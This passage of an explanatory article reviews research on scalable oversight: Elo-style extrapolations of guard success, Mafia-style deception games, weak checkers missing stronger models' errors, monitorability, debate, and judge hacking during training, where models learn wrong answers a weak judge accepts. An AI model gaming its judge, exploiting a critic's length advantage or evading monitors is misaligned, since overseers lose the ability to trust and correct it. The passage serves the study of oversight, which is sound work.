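These rates are rough extrapolations. The strongest model was only 274 Arena points above the weakest, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested models without flattening. The researchers' blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that, on the same assumption, success falls close to zero at gaps of around 1,000 points.

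Even a much better success rate might not be enough if the process has to be repeated for each new generation of models. If a chain succeeded 90% of the time and a single failure were permanent, the chance of never having failed would drop below half after seven generations (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

### Later tests with other tasks and newer models

Later researchers have tested parts of this account, mostly with different tasks. Their results support the idea that stronger models are harder to check, but also suggest that a single scale of ability is too simple.

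*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduced the game Mafia to one decision. A detective who knows who the Mafia member is tells a villager, the Mafia member denies it, and the villager decides whom to believe. Across 14,000 games between ten models, skill as the villager did not follow general ability. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

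Costa and Vicente also propose a different formula for the result:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the Mafia member's chance of winning, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds. The variable m is the Mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's ability to tell which of them is more credible. In the Elo formula, the guard's skill is subtracted from the opponent's, but here the villager's ability multiplies the difference between the two speakers' skills. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and a more skilled detective makes no difference. The formula predicted results well for combinations of models that the researchers left out when fitting it. It suggests that a good AI critic may be of little use to someone who can't tell a good criticism from a bad one.

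Games with a deliberate opponent are a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, which cause most of the harm in the public incident reports. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge whether the others' answers were correct. To compare detection fairly, they used questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

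Stronger models' wrong answers were much harder to catch. In mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot. Stronger models tended to make one error early on and then reason consistently from it, so the rest of the solution looked sound. Checkers also accepted a slightly larger share of the stronger models' correct answers, so they may have been more willing to accept any well-argued answer, as well as less able to spot mistakes.

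Using a better checker helped a lot on questions of medium difficulty but very little on hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. This is the clearest evidence from models that the errors left by more capable systems are less obvious. However, the models tested are now old, and none of the checkers were people.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found, on a small set of tasks, that more capable models were better both at monitoring other models and at going unnoticed. The ratio between the abilities of the monitor and the model it monitored helped predict how often the monitor missed something.

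But a checker's performance also depends on what it can see and how much computing time it has. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that weak checkers monitored a strong agent better when they had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if they could also read the agent's reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's ability and how easily a checker could learn what it needed from the model's reasoning. So a more capable agent isn't necessarily harder to oversee if its reasoning remains readable.

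*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate again with newer models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic argued for or against the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, including this one. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions they saw. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to accept the critic's argument as evidence and do less checking of its own. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that the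 gap between judge and critic matters as well as the gap between judge and solver.

### What happens when the overseer stays the same

Each guard in a chain is more capable than the last, but a person who approves an agent's actions doesn't become more capable when a company releases a new model. How quickly model guards improve doesn't matter for that person. In the rating formula, their E_G stays fixed, so the result depends only on whether E_H rises.

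Suppose a person wins half of their games against today's model, and next year's model is 400 points ahead of it in general ability. The person would win only 9% of games against the new model if opponents' skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability (a slope of 1), but still 50% if their skill doesn't change with general ability (a slope of 0). By this reasoning, people would do worse against newer models in Mafia and the code game, but equally well in debate and the wargame.

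But the flat results may not last. In the three-stage account, skill is flat both when players are too weak for extra ability to help and when nobody can improve further. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Newer models may have reached the point where extra ability makes them better opponents.

Training experiments also provide a rough analogy for an overseer who doesn't improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker, unchanging judge model as the reward. As training continued, the Gemini model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards went up while its accuracy went down. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

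Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every case by writing at length. The same technique might help a human judge, as long as the critic doesn't learn to exploit the person's weaknesses.

It's less certain that the capability gap itself determines how easily a judge is fooled. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with judges of different sizes. With the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, the share of the smaller model's answers accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With the largest Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even that judge accepted one of the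 larger model's solutions in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

In a comparison Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over the model it was judging was fooled 3.5 times sooner. If only the capability gap mattered, that judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled. How well a judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was eventually fooled better than the gap did. Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as capable as the model. Still, the result is a reason to measure how well a particular overseer performs a particular task rather than infer it from a difference in general ability.

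### Why the success rates do not apply directly to people

The scale that Engels and colleagues used doesn't include people. Chatbot Arena rates models, and the game ratings come from models playing each other. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier Mafia benchmark, whose ratings only compare models with each other. Users therefore have no rating from which to calculate their chance of catching an agent's mistake.

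The Arena ratings also reflect what people like in a chat. This is a particular problem for research on oversight, because training for human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making it more capable. A model rated 400 points higher may be better at tasks, better at pleasing people, or both, and these could have different effects on how often a person catches its errors.

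In Mafia and the wargame, guards also knew they were looking for an opponent. People who answer permission prompts are usually thinking about other work, and Anthropic's tester trial suggests that they often miss even clear dangers. Games between models can't measure this inattention, which can make human oversight fail no matter how small the capability gap is.

Other differences favour people. People and models make only some of the same mistakes, so a person could catch a problem that a whole chain of similar models had missed.

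The most direct comparison of human and model overseers suggests that they aren't interchangeable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in debates about unfamiliar scientific topics, while most model judges had no comparable gain and some became less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether human judges would do worse with more capable debaters.
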